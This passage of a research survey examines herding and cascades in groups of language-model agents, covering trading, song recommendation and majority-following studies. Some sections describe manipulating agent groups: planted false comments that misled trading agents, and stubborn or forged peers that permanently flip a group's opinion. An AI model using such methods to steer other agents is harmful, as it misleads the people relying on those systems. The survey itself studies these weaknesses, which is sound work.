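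How peers' answers were presented also made a large difference. When peers had graduate degrees and gave reasons, and answers that disagreed with the agent's own came first, agents switched 63% of the time and the groups were right on 29% of questions. When peers had high school diplomas and gave no reasons, and agreeing answers came first, agents switched 36% of the time and the groups were unanimously wrong on 53% of questions. More switching went with better results, probably because agents could judge the reasons instead of counting answers. Telling agents to be stubborn did not change how often they switched on these questions.

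### Delaying the herd

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, built agents that follow Bayes' rule. In each agent, a language model reduces a text, such as a product review, to a few simple observations. A separate program combines these with earlier agents' actions and chooses the best action. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that a sequence of such agents will form a cascade after a finite number of steps, even if each agent also shares a limited number of private observations. The herding follows from the program's use of Bayes' rule, so the proof doesn't show whether a language model that makes its own decisions would herd.

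Their remedy resembles having the first few players in the urn game guess independently. Agents reveal their own observations for a while, which improves the group's estimate but reduces their privacy. A controller decides when to stop this and let them herd. Under certain assumptions, the best policy is for agents to keep revealing observations until the group's belief crosses a threshold. A second version uses incentives to influence agents that the controller doesn't command directly. In both versions, the group still herds eventually, but with more evidence behind its choice.

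### Similar trades without copying

Trading agents can also act alike without seeing one another's trades. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Song (2026) studied agents that look up documents before they trade. The agents saw identical cryptocurrency prices and could not communicate. Song varied only the share of documents they had in common. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. The agents' combined positions became more volatile, and their average profits didn't consistently improve.

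Song calls this herding, but it differs from a cascade. In a cascade, agents start with different evidence but follow earlier choices instead. Song's agents acted alike because they had read the same things, which is what this report calls same-model agreement. Hiding earlier trades prevents a cascade, but these agents never saw earlier trades, so it would have changed nothing. Giving them different documents did make their trades less alike.

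Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar effect with newer models. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and fair value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is limited because seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them.

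Such correlation limits the benefit of adding agents. If the unexplained part of each agent's trade has variance σ², and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. In this experiment σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of the variance.

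Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which agents saw an estimate of the asset's fair value. The more language-model traders the market had, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only language-model traders, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. The researchers wrote the false comments, so each agent could have made this mistake alone, but because all the agents made it at once, none of them corrected the price.

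### How clear an agent's own evidence is

Hansen and Lee told their agents what the private signal meant and how accurate it was, so the agents could easily turn it into a value and compare that with the price. In one variation, the researchers made the signal harder to read by using red for good news and green for bad. Agents then followed their signals in 51% of decisions, down from 98.5% with the usual colors. Claude 3.5 got every trade backward. Llama 3 began to herd, and in one case it bought at a price of 99 on a bad signal, citing the rising price and earlier purchases. The reversal made little difference to Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models tested, so newer models may be less easily confused by such a change.

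Agents with no private signal may defer even more. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes agents that judge applications in sequence. Large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. The position paper attributes this to cascades that start with the first agent's decision. Agents running the same model may also tend to agree anyway, which could explain much of the result.

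These experiments suggest that language models tend to hold to a private signal when it is clear and fairly strong. Clarity alone is not enough, since the nine models were told exactly how accurate their clues were and still relied on advisers in the legal task. Ross and colleagues' traders also abandoned a clearly displayed estimate when the comments disputed it. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would use one model in one market and vary only how the prompt describes the signal.

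It is also unclear how many real agents have such a signal. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a conference discussion of Hansen and Lee's paper, Liu asks what would count as private information for an AI trader, since almost everything it can read is public. A trader without private information would be much like the song recommenders in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), which see what others chose but have no signal of known accuracy to weigh against it.

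## Language models recommending songs with visible counts

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji, Chen and Macy asked language models to recommend songs and showed them how often earlier agents had recommended each one. Most of the models followed these counts more than people did in a similar experiment. Hansen and Lee found the opposite for traders.

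### The Music Lab experiment

The human experiment, Music Lab, ran on a website. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers. Visitors saw the band and song names, chose which songs to listen to, rated them and could then download them.

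Some visitors saw nothing about anyone else's choices, while the others saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly assigned this second group to eight separate "worlds". Each world started at zero and counted only its own downloads, so the same market developed eight times. The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top for visitors who saw counts.

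Popular songs took a larger share of the downloads where counts were visible, and the winners varied more from world to world. Both effects were stronger with the ordered list. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, later analyzed listening and downloading separately and concluded that counts affected which songs visitors listened to but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. If so, a popular song would get more listeners, but each listener would still judge it independently. The evidence is partly indirect, since it includes a comparison among visitors who saw no counts, but a simulation based on this idea closely matched the results of both experiments.

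### Thirteen models, 17 worlds each

Hashemi and her co-authors generated 48 new songs with the music program Suno, so that the songs were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and used only the titles and lyrics. Every agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. An agent first saw all 48 titles and had to pick four. It then read the lyrics of those four and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised a song's count by one before the next agent began, and the agents exchanged no messages.

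| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles ordered by count, with counts |

This adds up to 12,960 agents for each model and 168,480 for all 13. Each world contained copies of a single model. Agents in the influence worlds saw the counts at both stages, first beside the titles and then beside the lyrics.

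### Three measures

All three measures compare how recommendations were spread over the songs. A song's appeal to a model is its share of that model's recommendations in the independent world, where the model sees no counts.

The first measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, describes how far an influence world moved from the independent one. If song i has share pᵢ in the influence world and appeal aᵢ, the divergence is

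D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / aᵢ)

The researchers added 0.5 to every count beforehand, because a song with no independent recommendations could otherwise make D infinite. D is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. With natural logarithms, D would be about 1.57 if all 48 songs had equal appeal but the agents in one world spread their recommendations evenly over only ten of them.

The second measure, unpredictability, comes from Music Lab and describes how much the eight worlds differ from one another. Eight worlds form 28 pairs. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in its share over all the pairs, then averaged the result over the 48 songs:

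uᵢ = (1/28) Σ |pᵢ in world j − pᵢ in world k|

U = (1/48) Σ uᵢ

Multiplying U by 24 gives the fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to move to other songs to match the shares in another world.

The third measure is a test of self-correction by van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. It splits the choices in a world into an earlier and a later half and counts each half separately. It then calculates the rank correlation between each half and the independent world, which is 1 if the songs are in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations for the two halves, the change is

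Δρ = ρ₂ − ρ₁

A positive change means that later choices were closer to what the group would have chosen independently.

### How far the counts moved the models

Seeing counts shifted every model's song shares away from those it produced when choosing independently. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and about four times under strong influence, where the titles were ordered. The ratio fell because ordering the titles raised the models' divergence by only about 65%, while the human figure must have more than tripled.

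When the order was random and no counts were visible, people still strongly favored songs near the top of the list, while most models chose about equally from every position. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which ranking affected unpredictability more than social influence did. Some of what looks like human herding under strong influence may therefore be a preference for the top of the page, so Hashemi and colleagues think their comparison is more likely to understate than overstate how much more the models are swayed by counts than people are.

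Unpredictability (U) also rose. For the eight models that do not reason step by step before answering, U was 0.029 under strong influence, so making one world match another would have required moving about 70% of its recommendations to other songs. Two random halves of the independent world differed by about 7%. Under strong influence, the share that would have to move was about 37% for the five reasoning models and 30% for people. Three reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, but none was under weak influence.

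The researchers also compared two predictors of a song's popularity in an influence world. They correlated the song's appeal with its share in that world, and its share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in the same world.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
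| Reasoning models, average | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Other models, average | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

The first 30 agents predicted later agents' choices better than the 1,440 agents in the independent world did, for all 13 models under strong influence and for every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. This is good evidence of copying. Agents running the same model would agree to some extent anyway, but without copying, the independent agents should be the better predictor because they are a much larger sample.

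The low human figure under weak influence is less informative. According to the supplement to Salganik and colleagues' paper, people downloaded a little over one song each on average, so the first 30 visitors made about 40 downloads across 48 songs, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. With so few downloads, the first 30 visitors' choices would have predicted later ones poorly even if later visitors had copied them to some degree.

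### Stronger models were less affected

Under strong influence, the non-reasoning models diverged 3.2 times as far as the reasoning models. GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of Google's open models in the experiment, diverged more than eight times as far as either. Every reasoning model except the small GPT-5 nano diverged less than every non-reasoning model.

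Susceptibility also fell as general capability rose, as measured by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other skills. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. But the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11, so these results don't clearly show whether reasoning or capability reduced susceptibility. Testing the same model with reasoning switched on and off would help separate the two effects.

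All 13 models are weaker than the best models of late 2026. If this trend continues, newer models should follow song counts less. Hashemi and colleagues expect this for simple tasks, but they warn that harder tasks, arguments between agents or rewards for conforming could increase herding instead.

Following counts less does not make a group's choices more varied. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all songs have equal shares and close to one when a single song has everything. Without counts, it was 0.19 for people, 0.40 for the non-reasoning models and 0.53 for the reasoning models. The models least inclined to copy already made the most concentrated choices, much as Ross and colleagues found among trading models.

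### Human worlds corrected themselves

In the Music Lab data, later choices moved closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 when songs appeared in random order and from 0.58 to 0.66 when they were ordered by popularity. In the one exception, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in all seven other worlds. Van de Rijt used samples of downloads by people who saw no counts, matched in size to the second half, to estimate how high the correlation could go. The samples had correlations of only 0.79 and 0.75 in the two experiments, which suggests that much of the correction had already happened.

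Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, ran a music market with 12,207 participants and reversed the popularity ranking partway through, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But when van de Rijt reanalyzed the 20 pairs of songs in which the reversal had put the weaker song ahead, its lead shrank in every pair, because the lead attracted too few extra downloads to maintain it.

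The language models showed no such consistent recovery. Correlations rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. That average includes GPT-5, which had little to correct because its shares under strong influence still had a correlation of 0.815 with its independent shares. It also includes Gemma 3 4B, for which the correlation was 0.118, so a change near zero would mean that its worlds had moved far from its independent shares and stayed there. An upper limit like van de Rijt's, calculated for each model, would show how much correction was possible.

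### Why an early lead can last

A small model shows how an early lead can persist even if agents never ignore their own preferences. It is only an illustration, and Hashemi and colleagues did not fit it to their data. Suppose a song has a share s of the first n recommendations and appeal a. The next recommendation goes to that song with probability

(1 − w)s + wa

where w is the weight on appeal and 1 − w is the weight on the current share. On average, each new recommendation closes about w/n of the gap between s and a. As n grows, one more recommendation changes the share less and less, so correction slows down. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−w), a rate that also follows from a general formula in Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*.

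Halving the gap requires 2^(1/w) times as many recommendations in total, or 4 times as many at w = 0.5 and 1,024 times as many at w = 0.1.

Suppose a song with an appeal of 5% has, by luck, received 25% of the first 100 recommendations. A world of 720 agents can produce at most 2,880 recommendations, and by then the song's expected share has fallen to about 9% at w = 0.5 but only to about 19% at w = 0.1. At w = 0.1, it would take 102,400 recommendations to reach 15%. An observer who stopped at 720 agents could easily mistake this slow correction for permanent lock-in. Hashemi and her co-authors say that their results do not rule out correction over longer sequences.

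At w = 0, the expected gap never shrinks. This case is the Pólya urn, which might start with one red and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, and with this start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Early draws have the most influence. The first draw moves the share of red from 50% to either 33% or 67%, while a draw from an urn with 50 balls of each color moves it by half a percentage point. Urns that start out identical therefore end up with very different shares, much like the parallel worlds of Gemma 3 4B.

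The weight on appeal can change over time. In Krumme and colleagues' simulation of Music Lab, the counts matter more as downloads accumulate. By the end of a world, at about 1,000 downloads, appeal had a weight of roughly 47% in the choice of what to hear in the grid and 17% in the ordered list, excluding the effect of position. People in the simulation still judge songs independently after listening, which limits how far a weak song can go.

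This second judgment may give less protection among language models, because their prompt repeated the counts beside the lyrics. The researchers suggest that a song with an early lead was more likely both to be selected and to receive a favorable verdict. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, one of the 13 models, mentioned popularity in every log. A useful follow-up would show counts when agents select songs and hide them when agents judge the lyrics. If early leads then faded, designers of recommendation systems would have a simple remedy.

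### When lock-in is permanent

Under the formula, a song's share always moves back toward its appeal eventually, as long as w is above zero. That result depends on agents responding smoothly to popularity. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) studies people who choose between two options and favor whichever is ahead, however narrow its lead. Suppose that 45% of people choose the worse option when the two are tied, 39% when it is slightly behind and 51% when it is slightly ahead. Once the worse option gets ahead, it attracts a majority of new choices, which can keep it ahead indefinitely.

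Lock-in is possible whenever the jump at the halfway point exceeds the better option's advantage in a tie. In this example, the jump is 12 percentage points and the advantage is 10 points (55% to 45%). In data from three earlier studies, lock-in always occurred when the jump was large enough and rarely otherwise. Nobody has measured this jump for the song-recommending models, but sorting the list by count might enlarge it, because a song that overtakes another in count also moves above it in the list.

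Limiting which options people see can also cause lock-in. In another experiment, van de Rijt asked people seven questions with two possible answers each, and started with false counts in which the less favored answer had about 93% of the choices. When everyone could pick either answer, the majority eventually switched to the better one on all seven questions. He then limited each person to the answers that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. This time, the majority locked in on the worse answer on two of the seven questions, because fewer and fewer people could choose the better one.

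Language models that selected songs by count limited themselves in a similar way, since they could recommend only songs they had selected. When agents could select 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell in all 13 models. Unpredictability fell only slightly, from 0.024 to 0.020, so reading more songs reduced the problem but did not remove it. Making the non-reasoning models' output less random did not help, and their average divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

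### Limits of the comparison

Nobody has run the same task with people. Music Lab visitors heard songs, while the agents read lyrics of 131 to 172 words. If songs seem more alike on paper than they sound, the agents had weaker preferences to weigh against the counts, and people reading the same lyrics might also have herded more. Visitors could also leave at any time, and the typical one listened to a single song and downloaded nothing, whereas every agent had to select four. Because of these differences, the ninefold and fourfold ratios are rough at best. Comparisons among the 13 models are more reliable because all of them had the same songs and instructions.

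Each population also consisted of one model, and its agents differed only in their personas. A real recommendation system might combine several models, or models and people. In experiments on debates between language models, *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* found that mixing different agents made the shift toward a biased consensus more gradual. A mixed population might therefore be less prone to runaway counts, although agents in the debates exchanged arguments rather than counts.

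A world that moves away from its independent shares is not necessarily worse. No song is objectively correct, and a song's independent share depends partly on whether its title attracts attention. In Music Lab, how often people clicked on a song was almost unrelated to how often those who heard it downloaded it. Counts can therefore help people find songs they like despite dull titles. When Krumme and colleagues extended their simulation of the ordered list to 100,000 listens, downloads rose from about 39 to 51 per 100 listens. Researchers could test whether counts helped or harmed the language models' choices by having agents read every song without counts, then checking whether the songs that became popular were the ones those agents would recommend.

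## Groups that follow the majority when no answer is right

In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026) had each agent support one of two meaningless labels, the letters k and z, after reading a list of the labels that all the other agents supported. Unlike the song recommenders, which had lyrics to judge as well as counts, these agents had only each other's choices to go on. No agent could be wrong, so the researchers measured only whether the group came to agree. The details below come from a 2024 preprint of the study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*.

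Each group started with half its agents on each label. At every step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it the list and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt did not tell agents to agree, and agents had no memory, so the list was the only trace they could use. A run lasted until the group was unanimous or each agent had chosen about ten times.

Many models prefer some labels to others, such as "yes" to "no", so copies of one model would agree even without influencing each other. The researchers therefore labeled the options with letters and randomly swapped which letter stood for which option between steps, so that a mild preference for one letter could not keep pushing the group toward the same option. The remaining agreement was herding rather than an information cascade, because the agents had no private signals to ignore.

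In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. All four models are now several generations old.

### The pull of the majority

Let m be the margin between the labels: the number of agents supporting the first label minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. A split of 30 to 20 gives m = 0.2. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent chose the first label closely followed

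P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and β is the pull of the majority. At β = 0 an agent flips a coin, and at very high β it always joins the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

Suppose β = 1.5 and the group is split 30 to 20. The next agent chooses the leading label with probability 64.6%. That is more than the 60% of agents who already support it, so the lead tends to grow. It stops growing when the two percentages are equal, which happens when

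m = tanh(βm)

At β = 1.5, the solution is a margin of about 0.86, or 93% of agents against 7%. At β = 0.8, the next agent chooses the leading label only 57.9% of the time, and the lead tends to shrink back to a tie. When m is small, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so a small lead grows if β is above 1 and fades if it is below. The rule is the same for both labels, so chance early on determines which one wins.

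Reaching unanimity requires a stronger pull toward the majority. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent with β = 1.5 picks the other label 4.7% of the time, so a group of 50 would have two or three dissenters per round of choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia calculate that a group of N agents quickly becomes unanimous only if β exceeds roughly ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. At that threshold, a unanimous group would produce about one dissenter per round.

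For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size beyond which unanimity became very unlikely. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the level needed for unanimity at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, had larger critical sizes.

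The AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these sizes with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can maintain relationships. The comparison is loose, because the researchers did not give people the same task. Agreement also declines more gradually than the term "critical size" suggests. By the formula, 1,000 agents with β = 2 would almost never be unanimous, but about 98% of them would support the same label.

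### Agreeing on a word without seeing the group

Agents can also reach agreement without seeing a list of everyone's choices. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each pick a word from the same short list. Both agents gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent's memory holds only its last five games, including its partners' choices, and no other information about the group.

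The researchers tested 11 pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", with four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. To simulate very large groups with less computation, they first recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given each possible memory. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities. Quadir said in a statement from City St George's, University of London, that group sizes ranged from two to a million.

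Flint and colleagues compared an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, with the word the group settled on. They found three effects:

- Interaction amplified a bias. Agents that mildly preferred "Mexican" to "American" formed groups that settled on "Mexican" more often than the mild preference would suggest.
- Interaction created a bias. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favored "African".
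- Interaction reversed a bias. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favored "gay".

In a standard mathematical version of the naming game, each agent's bias is fixed, so only amplification occurs. The other two effects are possible because a language model's preference can change once it has a history. For example, an agent might stick with one word after a failed match but give up the other. An earlier study of the same game, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), likewise attributes the bias to experienced agents, who were more likely than new ones to favor the eventual winner. Which word a group settles on also depends on the model. Agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his".

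One objection is that the models had read about the naming game in training and were repeating its known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that models doing this would not respond to a committed minority, a few agents that always use one word whatever their partners do. In the experiments, such minorities could overturn an established word. The differences between models are also evidence against a single memorized script.

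Larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair. In the 2025 preprint by Flint and colleagues, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as group size increased. A few chance matches early on can make either word win in a small group, but their effects average out in a large one, where the models' shared tendencies decide the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A few large Llama groups never settled on a word.

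This is compatible with the finding that large groups struggle to agree on a label. Agents choosing labels had to read a longer list as the group grew, and the majority influenced them less. An agent in the naming game remembers five games however large its group is, so group size changes only the role of chance.

### When agreement helps and when it harms

Agreement is useful when making the same choice matters more than which choice it is. A team of programming agents needs one date format and one name for each function, and almost any choice will do if everyone uses it. Following the majority can settle such questions without a leader or a long discussion. But De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that it "is a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Agents still need another way to divide up the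 work.

Even an arbitrary convention can have side effects. If agents running the same model had to agree on a default pronoun for an unnamed doctor, large groups might choose the same one every time, even though an agent tested alone would show hardly any preference. Flint and colleagues call this mismatch between the group's choice and its members' initial preferences "collective misalignment", though the choice need not conflict with human values.

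The harm is clearer when one option is better. Dolan describes a follow-up experiment by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models compared the lengths of lines and did similar visual tasks. The models were right every time when they answered alone, but after reading that a group had chosen the wrong line, they often chose it too. They did so more often when the prompt described the group as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

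### Majorities that the models would not choose themselves

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless labels with 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political or social, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", and a few were not, such as "cats" and "dogs". As before, an agent saw everyone else's current choice and picked one of the two. The researchers tested nine models and found that almost all the results fitted the earlier formula with one addition:

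P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here h is the model's own bias toward the first opinion, measured by the size of the opposing majority needed to cancel it. An agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when m = −0.2, meaning that 60% of the others hold the second opinion.

A majority for the opinion that the model disfavors can last only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than a limit that depends on β:

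|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The limit is 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so a stronger pull toward the majority lets a group resist a stronger bias. At β = 2 and h = 0.2, each agent in an evenly split group would choose the first opinion 69% of the time, and the group would normally move toward it. But if more than about 72% of agents start with the second opinion, the group tends to move toward that one instead and settle with about 94% holding it, despite the bias toward the first. This is a form of lock-in, where the better option is defined as the one the model itself prefers.

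In one experiment, 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B each started with one of two opinions, "gender self-identification" or "biological sex classification". From an even split, every run moved to gender self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with each opinion, and when 90% did, nearly all runs ended with biological sex classification. When the opinions were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups ended with renewable energy from every starting point. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B also overcame the initial majority on the gender question.

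According to the fitted formula, a majority holding the opinion the model disfavors could persist on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested the formula on 20 randomly chosen pairs per model by starting 95% of agents on the disfavored side, and it correctly predicted on which pairs the groups would recover. These percentages do not measure how often such majorities would arise, because the researchers created the majorities themselves.

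The prompt may also have encouraged conformity. It contained only a list of agents and their opinions, with no arguments or context, so a model could reasonably treat the list as the main information to use. Five versions of the prompt all produced the S-shaped curve, but some pairs could lock in under one wording and not another.

Larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. But among the song recommenders, more capable models followed counts less. One possible reason is that the song agents had lyrics to assess, while these agents had only a list, which a more capable model may read more reliably. Reasoning may also explain the difference, since De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues turned step-by-step reasoning off or to a minimum where the model allowed it, while the models that followed song counts least were reasoning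 models.

The two De Marzo studies also differ on the effect of group size. In the first, the majority's influence was weaker in larger groups for most models. In the second, it stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents for the three newer models tested, while the models' own bias tended to shrink. If the second result holds for other models, large groups will be at least as prone to lock-in as small ones.

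### How a few stubborn agents can tip a group

A group's own past choices can sustain an opinion after its original cause is gone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 Gemma agents that favored gender self-identification. The group switched to favoring biological sex classification and kept that opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents also changed the opinion of a group of 50, but the group returned to its original opinion after they were removed.

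On some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to cause a permanent switch. Since each agent responds only to the list of peers it sees, an attacker might get the same effect by forging that list, without using real agents.

The formula also implies that switching a group back to the opinion its members prefer can be much easier than pushing it away. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, pushing a large group away takes about 40 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones, but bringing it back takes only about four per 100. A locked-in majority near the limit is therefore fragile, somewhat like the urn-game cascade that one public ball can end. Further below the limit, where the bias is weak, the two numbers become nearly equal, and bringing the group back takes many more stubborn agents.

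### Predicting a group from a single agent

If one agent's responses were enough to predict what a whole group would do, developers could look for these problems before deploying thousands of agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested whether such predictions work for sharing cascades, in which a social media post spreads from agent to agent. Each of 1,000 agents saw only how many of its contacts had shared a political post, and reconsidered whether to share it whenever that number rose. All agents ran Mistral 7B, a small open model, and were prompted to maximize engagement.

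The researchers first queried a single agent 200 times for each combination of m contacts sharing a post and k contacts in total. The proportion of contacts sharing the post was not enough to predict whether the agent would share it too. An agent with 2 of 10 contacts sharing did so at most 1% of the time, while one with 20 of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

Repeated exposure matters too. If f(j, k) is the chance of sharing when j of k contacts have shared, the chance that an agent has shared by the time the number reaches m is

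F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, an agent with a 10% chance of sharing a post at each of five exposures has a 41% chance of sharing it at least once. A mathematical model using these measurements closely predicted how far posts spread in the full simulations, including how many initial sharers were needed to set off a large cascade. Some success was to be expected because the agents had no memory and saw the same prompts in both settings.

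Predictions failed when the researchers averaged the responses over different numbers of contacts. For three of the four posts, the averaged response predicted too much sharing. For a post supporting gun ownership, it predicted too little on a sparse network. An agent would share that post 82% of the time when one of its three contacts shared it, but the averaged response was 45%, so the prediction missed a cascade that grew from fewer than 2% of agents to about 73%. Predictions that used the response measured with 155 contacts for every agent were at least as inaccurate in all but one case.

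Measuring agents in context takes many queries. Covering up to 155 contacts took about two million per post, and agents with memories or different personas would need more. Baumann and Starnini also cite newer work in which far fewer committed agents could overturn a convention if they held the best-connected positions in a network. Detecting that weakness requires a test that includes who sees whom.

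In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula to the behavior of whole groups. They ran more than 10,000 communities, usually of 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. Each message stated a position and one reason for it, and the prompt marked some senders as friendly and others as unfriendly. The formula resembles the majority rule, but it gives each agent its own bias and weights friendly and unfriendly contacts differently.

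The formula predicted agents' next opinions from their current ones with 75–86% accuracy across four small models. This score gives equal weight to agents that change their minds and agents that don't, so always predicting no change scores 50%. Accuracy was 61–77% when the formula had to predict all eight rounds from the opening opinions alone. The formula did about as well on a mixed group of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, groups with the same agents, question and network often ended differently, so the formula was better at predicting how common each kind of outcome would be than at predicting a single group's outcome.

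The questions were two-choice mathematics problems and political statements. In mathematics, discussion raised accuracy on average, and for all four models, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than the reverse. In the fitted formula, agents with the correct answer had more influence on their neighbors, perhaps because correct answers are easier to defend convincingly. But the comparison did not control for computation. Discussion gave agents eight more rounds after their first answers, and independent agents might also have improved if they had spent those rounds checking their work.

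On the political statements, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. El and colleagues suggest that communication can amplify biases in the underlying models. As in the naming game, the agents' first answers did not reliably predict the group's final position.

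## Ant trails and ant colony optimization

Many ants leave pheromone on the ground as they walk between their nest and a food source, and later ants tend to take the path with the strongest scent. Like the agents that chose between meaningless labels, an ant at a fork has little information except what others did. Yet colonies often settle on the shorter of two paths without any ant comparing them. Around 1990, Deneubourg, Goss and their colleagues in Brussels showed when this works and when it fails. Marco Dorigo then turned the idea into a family of algorithms called ant colony optimization, in which a programmer can change each part of the process separately.

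### Two equal branches

Deneubourg's team connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by a bridge with two branches of equal length. At first neither branch had any pheromone, so the ants chose at random. By chance a few more ants took one branch, so its scent grew stronger and more ants followed. Eventually almost the whole colony used the same branch. When the researchers repeated the experiment several times, the colony settled on each branch in about half the trials, according to *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006).

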